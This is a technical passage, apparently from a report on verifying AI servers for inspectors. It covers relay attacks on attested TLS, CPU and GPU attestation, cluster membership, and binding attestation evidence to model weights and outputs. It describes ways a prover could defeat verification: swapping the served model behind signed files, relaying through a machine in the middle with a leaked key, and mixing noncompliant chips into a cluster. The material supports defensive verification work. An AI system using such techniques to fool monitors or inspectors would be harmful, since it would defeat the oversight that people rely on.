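A public key helps tie the evidence to the connection, because the client checks that the other side can sign with the matching private key. If that key exists only inside the TEE, the connection must involve the TEE. But the evidence can't prove that the key exists only there.

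Sardar and colleagues mention several ways a copy of the private key can leak, including bugs in the software and systems that load the private key into the TEE from outside at runtime, and poor randomness. A flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors made a random-number instruction return values that were not random enough, while reporting success. Software that relied on those values could have generated keys that an attacker might guess. The researchers don't claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

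The TEE can close this gap by including in the evidence a value derived from the connection's shared secret. Only the two ends of a connection can compute that secret, g^xy, and a machine in the middle has a different secret with each side. The client compares the TEE's value with one derived from its own secret. The two match only if the TEE is at the other end of the connection, even if an attacker has a stolen signing key.

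The researchers' own repair is similar. It adds a cryptographic value to the evidence and changes the server's signature message, and it achieves G2. Sardar and colleagues nevertheless consider a tie to the handshake key insufficient, because at that stage the client's handshake key protects only its Finished message, while the application key protects the secrets the client wants to send.

Achieving G3 during the handshake involves a circular dependency. The application key depends on all messages up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence. The server therefore can't compute the key until it has the evidence, which it can't create without knowing the key. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake alone may not be able to achieve G3 without further assumptions.

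The risk depends on how easily a private key can leak. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a vulnerability database, an attacker targeting Cocos AI needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor to get the key. Sardar and colleagues say that attestation during the handshake fails even without physical access. Both can be right for different systems, since an attacker can get a key that was loaded from outside or exposed by a bug without attacking the chip.

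A leaked private key is a more pressing worry for an inspector than for a cloud customer, because the server's owner may want a copy of the key. The owner could get one by running software that accepts a private key from outside the TEE, a feature that might look like an ordinary convenience for administrators. The inspector could rule this out only by examining the measured software.

### Disclosure and aftermath

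The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. Such vulnerabilities usually get a severity score from 0 to 10 and an entry in the CVE catalog, a public list of security flaws. Sardar and colleagues list most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2025 | The researchers notify a vendor |
| January 11, 2026 | They inform the IETF |
| February 27, 2026 | Cocos AI publicly acknowledges the relay attacks |
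| March 23, 2026 | Cocos AI publishes a security advisory with a score of 7.8 |
| March 26, 2026 | The CVE catalog lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a score of 7.5 |
| July 17, 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declares its reference code vulnerable to relay attacks |
| July 22, 2026 | The project archives the code |
| July 23, 2026 | The authors of the TLS-a draft withdraw it |
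| July 29, 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast, with a score of 7.4 |
| August 16, 2026 | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1 |
| September 3–4, 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, publishes five advisories and moves two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation |
| October 20, 2026 | Meta updates its white paper on Private Processing |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the researchers' finding that its product and the other implementations they examined were vulnerable. The CVE entry covers versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2. Oina and Miladinovic later announced in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI had moved to a design that binds evidence to the handshake key. This design meets G2, but the evidence still doesn't cover the application key.

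The August advisories concern simpler mistakes. In one, Cocos AI's code for AMD processors could accept evidence whose free field was empty or missing, even though the design called for a binding. In the other, the code for Intel processors could associate evidence with the wrong session. Even when the protocol is sound, a verifier therefore has to test whether the software rejects evidence with a missing or wrong value.

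In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues counted Contrast and Private Processing as the remaining vulnerable implementations. They had already reclassified Meta's system because its updated specification combined a nonce with the server's public key. They caution that the vendors they name are not necessarily less secure than others, since outsiders can't easily review closed products.

According to Meta's October white paper, the server's attestation software generates a new key pair for each request. The signed report still includes nothing derived from the connection's shared secret, an element the researchers consider essential. But a key stolen from one connection should be useless for the next, so an attacker would have to steal each key while its connection is being set up.

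Meta still relies on the nonce to defend against stolen certificate keys, but the nonce does not stop a machine that has the key and can also obtain new evidence from the TEE.

Private Processing has another layer that makes diversion harder for outsiders. The phone encrypts its requests with a public key, and only Meta's gateway holds the matching private key, so the outside company that relays the traffic can't simply send a user to malicious TEEs. But Meta holds the gateway's key, so this layer doesn't protect against Meta's insiders, whom the company also counts as possible attackers.

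### Requesting evidence after the handshake

The leading alternative is to wait until the connection has all its keys before attesting. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, specifies how to do this using two existing features of TLS.

The first is exported keying material. Once a handshake is complete, an application can ask TLS for a value derived from the connection's secrets. Both ends get the same value, which differs from one connection to the next. An earlier IETF standard, RFC 9266, uses such a value to tie login protocols and other applications to a TLS 1.3 connection.

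The second feature is the exported authenticator, from RFC 9261. It allows either side to ask the other for a certificate and a new signature at any time after the handshake. The draft adds a place for evidence in this reply. With a server as the attester, the process works as follows:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake, in which the server proves its long-term identity.
2. The client sends a request for an authenticator and indicates that it wants evidence. If a separate verifier will appraise the evidence, the request contains that verifier's nonce.
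3. The server's software asks TLS for an exported value that depends on this request, and hashes it together with the server's public key.
4. The TEE signs evidence that contains the resulting hash.
5. The server returns its certificate, the evidence, a signature made with its private key, and a closing check value.
6. The client computes the same hash from its own end of the connection. It compares the result with the hash in the evidence or has the verifier do so, and rejects the evidence if they differ.
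7. The verifier checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurements with its policy.

The two calculations in the third step are:

```
exported value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", request context, 32)
binding value  = Hash(public key || exported value)
```

The number 32 is the length of the exported value in bytes. In the opening example, the machine that answers the evaluators' questions would have one connection to them and another to the TEE. The TEE would sign a value from its own connection, which would not match the value from the evaluators' connection. The check would therefore fail even if the machine in the middle had a copy of the server's private key.

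Tying evidence to an encrypted connection depends on the software in the TEE computing the binding value from its own connection. If the software accepts a value from outside instead, the machine in the middle can supply the one the evaluators expect. The verifier therefore has to make sure that the approved software doesn't accept binding values from outside.

A formal proof of the remedy was still in progress in 2026. Sardar wrote in April that the researchers were working with others to verify solutions. In September, Sardar and colleagues still said only that they believed post-handshake attestation can achieve G3. The evidence for the attacks on the older designs is therefore stronger than the evidence that the new design resists them.

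The specification is also unfinished. In the July 2026 version, one passage has the client compute the exported value with the label "Attestation Binding", while another uses "Attestation". Two programs that followed different passages would get different values and reject each other's genuine evidence.

Until the evidence arrives, the client is connected to a server it has not checked, so it must not send anything confidential. Application developers also have to fit the additional messages into their own protocols. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) proposes a common format for these messages that requires no change to TLS.

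### The case for attesting during the handshake

Some people think attestation can take place during the handshake. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) published a revised design for this in August 2026, in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. Four of its five authors also helped write the draft on exported authenticators.

They see practical advantages in keeping everything inside TLS. Application code, which tends to be less secure than widely shared components, is not involved in the check. Existing applications need at most a configuration change. Both sides also know whom and what they are dealing with as soon as the handshake ends, so an application has no chance to send data too early.

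Their new binding value covers both sides' contributions to the key exchange. Leaving out the length settings, the server computes:

```
base   = Expand(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello...ServerHello))
binder = Expand(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key))
```

Expand is a standard function for deriving one value from another. The zero replaces the usual secret, so anyone who knows the two messages and the server's public key can compute the binder, which is what the critics object to.

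Sheffer and colleagues reply that the value must be unique to the connection but doesn't have to be secret. The client and server each contribute a new random number and a new key share, so no two connections have the same binder. An eavesdropper can see the key shares but can't complete the connection, because it lacks the secret numbers behind them. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that the design is as resistant to relay attacks as one based on exported keying material.

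They caution, though, that attested TLS, as a purely cryptographic protocol, guarantees only that the TEE has the server's private key. Someone has to establish separately that the TEE generated the key, that the key never leaves it, and that the TLS software works correctly. If TLS runs outside the TEE, a compromised host could send the TEE binding values to sign. They answer that a properly designed TEE first checks each value against its own key, but some existing TEEs accept a single value without checking it.

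Sardar and colleagues were not persuaded, reporting that both a ProVerif model and a pen-and-paper proof show the revised design to be insecure and that some members of the working group reproduced the problem. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation. On the published evidence, the critics have the better case, although neither side had proved its own preferred design secure.

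The two sides also disagree about how to handle long connections. Evidence goes out of date, so a client that stays connected for days will want newer evidence. Sardar and colleagues argue that this need makes post-handshake attestation necessary anyway, and that a second mechanism inside the handshake only adds complexity. A client that needs evidence only once can request it immediately after connecting.

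Sheffer and colleagues consider several ways to renew evidence. One, which they call a workaround, is to open a new connection before closing the old one. An inspector who wants to watch a server for months would have to reconnect for each renewal or use one of the post-handshake methods.

Attesting during the handshake also raises a privacy concern, because the server sends its evidence before the client has identified itself. Sheffer and colleagues note that any unauthenticated client that completes the handshake can then read the evidence. The server can limit this by presenting a verifier's summary instead of the full evidence. With exported authenticators, a server could ask for the client's certificate first, which might suit an AI company willing to show its hardware details to inspectors but not to the public.

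### Protocol failure and hardware failure

Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the TEEs still isolated their workloads and signed accurate evidence, and that only the protocol failed, because it did not tie the evidence to the right connection. He disagrees with some news headlines that presented the findings as a failure of confidential computing as a whole. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but this part of his argument fits the study, whose attacks do not require a broken attestation key.

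Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare its severity score of 7.5 with those of recent hardware attacks, which range from 2.5 to 5.9 or have no score. The comparison is weak evidence, because a missing score doesn't mean an attack is harmless. *TEE.fail* has no CVE entry, but it may matter more than the relay attacks to an inspector whose prover has physical access to the servers.

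They also cite Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as having confirmed their results, but the statement they quote is about something broader. A spokesperson said that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty and doesn't remove the dependence on other services such as identity and key management.

Van Lare recommends attesting each TEE before any connection exists and giving a shared secret only to those that pass. The TEEs use the secret to set up their connections, so a machine without it can't connect. This avoids the handshake's timing problem, but it relies on the secret staying inside the TEEs, much as the older designs rely on the server's private key staying there. Anyone who extracts the secret can impersonate an attested machine until the secret's owner replaces it.

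*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* proposes TLSLatch, a system that attests that the server's key share for the current connection originated inside the protected environment. It keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. Operators would not have to change their applications, TLS libraries or certificates, which could make TLSLatch easier to adopt than exported authenticators, which need application support.

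### Connections behind the first one

Even a perfect binding covers only one connection, and an AI service often has several in a row. In Private Processing, the phone connects to a TEE that Meta calls the orchestrator. The phone has no direct connection to the TEEs that run the models. The orchestrator passes them the request and combines their results into an answer.

Meta also uses attested connections between these machines. The orchestrator checks each model server's evidence against a policy that combines its own requirements with those the phone sent. For settings such as the minimum firmware version, it uses the stricter of the two. The phone can check the orchestrator's software, but it has to rely on that software to reject any model server that doesn't meet the policy.

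An inspector who questions a model through such a front end is in the same position. If the approved front-end software forwarded questions to unattested machines, the company could connect a different model behind it without disturbing the inspector's connection. The inspector would have to examine how the front end chooses and checks the machines behind it, and repeat this for every further connection up to the one that reaches the model.

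## Tying evidence from CPUs, GPUs and clusters together

The last link to verify in an AI server is between the CPU and the GPUs, which do most of the model's calculations. A confidential VM's evidence covers only the CPU and its software, so an inspector who checks only that evidence learns nothing about the GPUs. WhatsApp's Private Processing originally had this gap because its servers did not verify the evidence from their GPUs.

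A GPU can produce its own evidence, but this can't replace the CPU's. Intel (2026) explains in the documentation for its verification service, Trust Authority, that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. The confidential VM has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data flow between them. Many AI servers contain eight GPUs, so an inspector may need evidence from nine or more chips in one machine, and a reason to believe that the chips are all in that machine.

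### How a GPU attests

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few detailed specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how the system works from patents, talks, open-source driver code and their own experiments. Attestation goes as follows:

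1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, boot code that nobody can change loads and authenticates the firmware. The GPU measures certain hardware fuses and derives an attestation key from the results. The device identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key.
3. A verifier inside the confidential VM collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the GPU's driver. It swaps the root certificate for its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
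4. The verifier requests a report. The GPU puts the verifier's nonce in the report and signs it with the attestation key, a step that *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a confidential AI platform, also describes.
5. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. Another part identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
6. The verifier uses these versions to download signed lists of reference values from Nvidia, and compares each measurement with the values allowed.
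7. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

Secure boot alone would not be enough, because signed firmware can have known flaws and anyone who controls the host can change the GPU's security settings. The report lets the verifier detect both.

The verifier depends on Nvidia at almost every step. Nvidia runs three separate services that provide reference values, report revoked certificates, and check GPU evidence on the verifier's behalf. This suits a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia. If the verifier is a state that doesn't trust Nvidia, Baker and colleagues suggest that it create the reference values jointly with the prover, by emulating a compliant startup inside a system that keeps the prover's code private.

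It is unclear which security processor on the GPU signs attestation reports. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's patents name one and an Nvidia presentation names another. A cloud user would see no difference, but an inspector who wanted to examine the circuit that guards the signing key would first have to find out which processor to look at.

### What the GPU's report leaves out

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two GPUs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. For each GPU, it gives the hardware model, a unique identifier and the firmware version, and shows that debugging is off, secure boot is on, the nonce matched and the certificates are valid. It has no entry for the AI model, the data or the calculations. A GPU that passes all these checks can still run any AI model, as can a server whose TPM shows a correct startup, so the verifier needs other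 evidence, such as a digest of the weights, to learn which one is running.

The driver version listed in the result does not show that the GPU has checked the driver, as the security firm CENSUS warns in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of H100 GPUs with Intel processors on Google Cloud. The GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself, which runs in the confidential VM. A malicious driver could interfere with the encrypted session between the VM and the GPU while the GPU's report stayed correct. The verifier therefore has to check the driver through the CPU's evidence, for example by requiring the VM to verify its file system against a known hash.

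CENSUS also points out that the "ready" state does not appear in the report. This state prevents work from starting too early, but the verifier can't confirm it from the GPU's signature.

In Intel's sample, the certificate chain for the GPU's report expires on December 31, 9999, so a verifier can't count on a stolen key expiring and has to rely on Nvidia revoking its certificate. Hopper GPUs also have limited physical protection. They guard their memory with access controls instead of encryption because Nvidia's threat model excludes anyone who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia considers such attacks highly impractical, but an inspector would have to decide whether that holds for a state that owns thousands of the chips.

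### The encrypted session between VM and GPU

Attestation tells the VM that a GPU is genuine. The two then need a way to exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, which the host may be able to tap or alter. On Hopper, the driver in the VM and a processor on the GPU set up a session with SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. Both sides derive the rest of their keys from one shared master secret. Gu and colleagues counted them:

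```
 6   keys for the GPU's system processor
 6   keys for its security processor
32   keys for 8 copy engines (2 directions x 2 kinds of software x 8)
--
44   keys in total
```

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly, so the VM encrypts data for the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can see. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in protected GPU memory. Results take the same route back. Each channel keeps counters that advance with every message, so an old message fails its check if someone inserts it again.

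*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference MLSys, examined six paths that data takes between the VM and the GPU. It concluded that the system protects bulk data but "not always the context around it". For instance, commands were encrypted, but the headers of the queues that held them were not, and the duration of a transfer hinted at its size. These leaks matter mostly to the company that wants its work kept private. They do little harm to an inspector because they don't let a false GPU pass as a genuine one.

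The study also reports that the GPU hides 99.78 percent of its control registers from the host. In the underlying experiment from the 2025 paper, a program read every position in the GPU's 16-megabyte control area. With confidential computing off, most reads returned errors, and only 7.94 percent returned a usable value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, returned a usable value. The drop from 7.94 to 0.02 percent is still large, and it is a better measure than the 99.78 percent figure because most positions were already unreadable with confidential computing off. Nvidia has not documented what the 1,042 positions do.

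### Joining CPU and GPU evidence

*TEE.fail* showed in 2025 that Nvidia's GPU reports were not bound to the particular confidential VM using the GPU, so a verifier who no longer trusts the CPU's evidence can't rely on the GPU's either.

As long as the CPU's evidence is sound, software inside the VM can tie it to the GPU's evidence. The CPU's evidence identifies this software, so the verifier can examine the source code to check that the software requests a report only from the GPU it has a session with. Several published designs pass the result to a remote verifier.

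Intel Trust Authority supports composite evidence, where client software collects evidence from the CPU and GPUs separately and sends it all to Intel in one request. Intel checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service, and returns one signed result containing both verdicts. In Intel's sample, the GPUs share a single nonce.

A shared nonce shows that all the evidence is fresh, but not that the chips are in the same server. Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a different server from the CPU, as long as the GPU's driver runs where the GPU is. The signed result therefore records several successful checks, but the verifier still needs the VM's software to establish that the parts are connected.

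Intel's service also depends on Nvidia's. If Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result, and the nonce may expire in the meantime. Intel offers a local component that does Nvidia's part of the check, but it still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. CENSUS warns users to compare the signed result with the original evidence, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug that made this a practical concern and reported it to Intel.

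Composite attestation did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tried it in April 2025, so the firm linked the CPU and GPU attestations manually. The client sent a nonce to a server program in the VM. The program created a certificate and put the nonce and the certificate's hash in the free field of the CPU's evidence. After checking this evidence, the client opened an encrypted connection with the same certificate and asked for the GPU's attestation. The shared certificate showed that one server program had supplied both attestations. However, the program generated the GPU's nonce itself instead of using one from the client.

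*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes another approach, used in a system for renting GPUs from strangers. The VM first obtains a report on all attached GPUs, then embeds it, along with details of the machine, in the free field of the CPU's evidence. That field holds 64 bytes in Intel's format, enough for a hash of the GPU report but not the report itself. A verifier who receives both reports can detect if someone swapped the GPU report after the CPU signed. But the GPU report doesn't authenticate the CPU, so anyone with a stolen CPU key could put the hash of any GPU report in the field.

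Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *CCxTrust*, apply the same idea to a TEE and a TPM. They wanted to prevent an attacker from splicing together separate reports that do not belong to one machine. In one version of their protocol, the TPM receives the TEE's report and signs it together with its own measurements:

```
composite report = Sign(TPM attestation key,
                        PCR values || nonce || TEE report)
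```

In the other version, the TEE's report contains the TPM's quote. The researchers built a prototype with an AMD processor and a TPM, which required a new TPM command. Composite attestation was 24 percent more efficient than two separate attestations, partly because the software had to call the hardware only once. The researchers also formally proved the protocol secure, but the proof does not cover side-channel attacks. The design also has the TPM record a GPU's measurements, but the prototype did not include a GPU.

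Nesting alone shows that the outer signer had the inner report, not that the two chips share a circuit board. Shang and colleagues address this by having a certificate authority, run by the cluster's owner, check each machine when it joins the cluster and certify the keys of both its TEE and its TPM. In AI verification, the owner is the prover, so the inspector would have to run this authority or watch it closely.

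### Standards for attaching devices

These methods all rely on software in the VM to report correctly which GPU it uses. Newer hardware handles part of this in the chips, using a design called Trusted I/O, which combines SPDM with two other standards. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware and detects changes to it. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) defines the stages by which a VM takes control of a device. Intel's version of Trusted I/O is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

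Gu and colleagues describe the process in general terms:

1. The host assigns a GPU to a confidential VM and contacts a security manager on the GPU through SPDM.
2. A trusted component on the CPU's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the VM.
3. The VM decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it does, the GPU can read and write the VM's private memory directly. The CPU's memory hardware keeps out devices that the VM has not accepted.

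Trusted I/O removes the need for the staging buffer, which slows things down and requires software developers to decide which data to encrypt, so they may overlook some. It also makes it harder for an attacker to have the VM check one GPU but send its data to another, because the same protocols cover both the check and the link. The remote verifier does not observe any of this, so it needs evidence from the VM that records which GPU the VM accepted. It still has to trust the CPU that enforces the decision.

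### From one GPU to a whole rack

Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so they run on several GPUs that constantly exchange data. In Nvidia's servers, this data travels over NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs. Attesting each GPU separately doesn't protect the data from someone who can tap or alter that connection.

Support for confidential computing across several GPUs came slowly on Hopper. CENSUS found in April 2025 that the driver and firmware did not yet allow protected transfers between GPUs. In July, Gu and colleagues could still attach only one GPU to each confidential VM. According to an Nvidia talk they cite, NVLink traffic on Hopper would stay unencrypted even with several GPUs. By June 2026, Intel's service could attest up to eight H100 (Hopper) or B200 (Blackwell) GPUs in one request.

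Blackwell closed the gap in the link. It encrypts both the PCIe connection and the NVLink connections between GPUs, and a GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Blackwell was also expected to support Trusted I/O, according to the 2025 IBM paper.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends this to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production.

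| Generation | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Extent of protection or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted through a staging buffer | NVLink unencrypted | One GPU per VM in mid-2025; up to eight GPUs per attestation request by June 2026 |
| Blackwell | Encrypted | NVLink encrypted | Up to eight GPUs per attestation request by June 2026 |
| Rubin | Encrypted | NVLink encrypted | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

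The claims about Rubin come from Nvidia and press coverage. The IBM and CENSUS teams tested Hopper, and their findings, favorable or not, may not apply to the newer Rubin chips.

Encryption protects the traffic between chips, but an inspector also has to know which chips are at the ends of the links. VentureBeat's argument that customers can now verify their systems cryptographically, instead of relying on a cloud provider's contract, is therefore partly true for an inspector. Intel's attestation result gives details for each GPU and an overall verdict, which shows only that every GPU in the request passed. To check that they are the right GPUs, the inspector has to compare their identifiers with a list of the server's chips. The list also reveals missing GPUs, since a request that covers only seven of a server's eight GPUs can still pass.

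### Which chips belong to the cluster

Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs in many racks. Baker and colleagues consider a prover that builds a cluster by mixing compliant chips, which record their work, with chips that do not. The noncompliant chips could exchange data without logging it, or a CPU could send unrecorded instructions, and every compliant chip would still produce valid evidence.

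Two remedies have been proposed. In the first, the chips check one another. Each compliant chip requires the others in its cluster to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that they also run the mandated software. The verifier doesn't have to reconstruct the cluster afterwards, because the compliant chips have already checked its members. But the verifier has to issue a certificate for every chip, and the prover may worry about giving a rival state that much influence over its equipment.

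In the second approach, the main CPU keeps track of the chips in its cluster and lists them in the workload certificate, the proposed record of what the cluster computed. Suppose a company declares a cluster of 1,024 GPUs and the certificate lists 1,016. The inspector can ask about the missing eight, which might be in a server under repair. If the certificate lists 1,032, the inspector can ask why there are eight more than declared. This approach requires less of the GPUs, but the CPU must detect every chip that takes part, and its software must list them all.

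Both remedies depend on secure boot to keep the required software in place on the compliant chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough for this, and they have the same doubt about the CPUs in the same cluster.

A list made at the start of a run can also go out of date if someone reconnects the cables. To show that the connections stay the same, Baker and colleagues suggest encryption, occasional challenges between chips, electronic measurements or tamper-evident security cameras. Encryption seems the most practical within a server or rack, since Nvidia already provides it there. However, it conflicts with another of their verification methods, network taps, which need to read the data passing between chips. They suggest giving the keys to analysis chips that the prover oversees, if the hardware permits. Otherwise,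 the cluster could normally run without confidential computing and use it only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware.

Some software already checks clusters one machine at a time. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. Each machine submits a report combining evidence from its CPU and GPUs, and a verification service checks the parts together. The CPU remains each machine's anchor of trust.

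Joining these results across a large AI cluster is harder. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 requests to Intel's service, at eight GPUs per request. The inspector would get an accurate result for each server, but the results wouldn't show that those servers worked on the same training run, or that no others took part. Membership lists could show this, but they were still only proposals in late 2026.

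## Tying evidence to model weights and outputs

An inspector who knows which chips answered a question still has to find out which model they were running. Developers already identify models by signing the files that contain them. Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. It uses the format of in-toto, a framework for signed records about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, identified by its hash, and a predicate, which is the claim about that subject. A simplified statement about an evaluation could look like this:

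```
subject:    model-A, SHA-256 = 7f3c...
predicate:  refused 98 percent of the requests in test set T
signature:  made with the evaluator's key
```

The name "model-A" is only a label, but anyone who has the model file can compare its hash with the one in the statement and detect a change to even one of the model's billions of weights.

A verifier who queries a server over the internet has no file to hash. The company can keep the signed files for model A on disk and load model B into memory. Model A's signature remains valid because it covers only the files. To detect this swap, software that the verifier can check has to hash the weights as the server loads them, and the hardware has to sign the hash.

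### A model hash in a TPM register

Signed logs of an AI agent's actions have the same gap. Such a log can record each action, who authorized it and its result. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that every entry comes from the software whose integrity is in question. If the operator swaps the model, the log can still be well formed and correctly signed.

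In a small experiment, Sokolov combined a log of this kind with a TPM quote. During a simulated startup, software extended four of the TPM's registers, the last with a hash that stood for the model. After the agent acted, the software combined the hash of the outcome with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM signed the result together with the registers. The verifier compared the registers with values recorded earlier from a good startup.

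| What Sokolov changed | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The model's hash in the register | Contested: the signature was valid, but the register did not match |
| The nonce, while presenting the old quote | Expired |
| The outcome in the log, while keeping the original quote | Rejected |

The second row is the substitution that a signed file can't reveal. Sokolov lists five caveats:

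- The TPM was a software emulator, so no hardware protected its keys.
- The verifier was a simplified stand-in that did not check a manufacturer's endorsement.
- The log was synthetic.
- The match between these verdicts and the IETF's draft formats for attestation results is provisional.
- The experiment tried only one way of reaching each verdict, and the "model" in the register was an invented hash, not the hash of real weights.

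The last caveat matters most to an inspector because a company that wanted to cheat would try to run one model while recording the hash of another. The experiment shows that a verifier would notice a wrong hash in the register, but not how to ensure that a server records the right one.

### Linking the model, the input and the output

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash real weights inside a confidential VM that uses an Nvidia H100 GPU. They designed the system for people who want to run a language model on one another's private data. For example, a physician could ask whether a patient's symptoms fit a certain diagnosis without seeing the patient's file. Since the participants don't trust the server's owner, they need proof of which model read the data. The TEE produces three linked attestations:

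```
model      s_M   = Sign(TEE key, Hash(weights), nonce)
input      s_in  = Sign(TEE key, Hash(input), nonce)
inference  s_inf = Sign(TEE key, Hash(system prompt, s_in, s_M, output), nonce)
```

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's question. Inference means running a trained model to get an output.

| Attestation | What the verifier compares | Substitution it rules out |
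|---|---|---|
| Model | The hash of the weights with the hash of the expected model | Different weights in the TEE |
| Input | The hash of the input with the question that the verifier sent | An altered question or document |
| Inference | The combined hash with the system prompt, the output and the other two attestations | An output that came from another model, another input or another system prompt |

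The model and input attestations alone don't prove which model produced an answer. A company could load model A into the TEE, obtain genuine attestations for it and for the inspector's question, and then return an answer that model B generated on a different machine. The inference attestation exposes this because the TEE signs the output together with the other two attestations. If the company replaces the answer, the new answer's hash won't match the one in the inference attestation.

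As with other evidence from a TEE, the verifier also has to check the software that produced it, in this case to make sure the software hashes the weights it actually uses.

The TEE hashes the weights only once, when it starts. This took about a minute for each of the three models that Duddu and He tested, which had 7 to 9 billion weights each. After that, hardware attestation added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the time needed to answer questions about a document. Duddu and He reduced this to 0.005 percent or less by having the TEE create its own signing key, attest the key once, and sign later results with it. Like the older designs for attested TLS, this shortcut relies on the key staying in the TEE, because anyone with a copy could sign an answer from any model.

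The saving is greater for models that answer quickly. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) found that attesting each answer in hardware added between 40 and almost 4,000 percent to the computing time in *Laminator*, an earlier system for small models. Using a signing key inside the TEE reduced the added time to between 17 and 117 percent.

Hashing the model again for every proof is slow. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PAL\*M* on Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. A single answer took 14.5 seconds without the attestation measurements and 43.3 seconds with them. When one proof covered a chat of 50 questions, the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds.

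The verifier gets a more recent hash in return. A hash taken at startup does not reveal later changes to the weights in memory. Bratus and colleagues, for example, altered a login program after the system had measured it, and the earlier measurement did not reveal the change. The TEE prevents the host from making such a change, so the remaining question is whether the approved software can load new weights without hashing them.

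### Watermarks checked while the model runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checks the weights repeatedly during use. It is meant to let phone makers and other device vendors ensure that only approved language models run on their hardware, even after a reseller has had access to it. The TEE on such a device usually has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far too little for a language model, so the model runs outside the TEE, which inspects a few pieces of the model at a time.

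Before shipping the device, the vendor adds a watermark to each of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes text. The vendor slightly adjusts the weights until the layer's response to certain secret inputs encodes a chosen string of bits. The device stores the secret inputs and the information needed to read the watermarks in encrypted form. It then repeats the following check at a fixed interval, by default every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model generates:

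1. A timer in the TEE starts the check, and the TEE picks a few layers at random.
2. The system copies those layers into the TEE.
3. The TEE runs the secret inputs through each layer and decodes the bits.
4. If any bit is wrong, the TEE blocks the model.

Because each check covers only some layers, an altered layer can escape it. Suppose the model has n layers, of which someone has altered t, and the TEE checks k layers in each of r rounds. The probability that every round misses the change is

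```
P = ( C(n - t, k) / C(n, k) )^r
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 36-layer model with four altered layers and four checked per round. One round misses the change with probability 0.61. After ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, the probability is 0.61 to the power of 10, or about 0.7 percent. If only one layer has changed, the same formula gives 0.89 for one round and 31 percent for ten, so small changes take much longer to find.

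In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, every watermarked layer passed the checks and every layer without a watermark failed. The checks increased the time per token by 8 to 9 percent and energy use by about 7 percent. Running the whole model inside the TEE, one segment at a time, would have increased the time per token by 473 to 626 percent. The watermarks barely affected the quality of the models' text.

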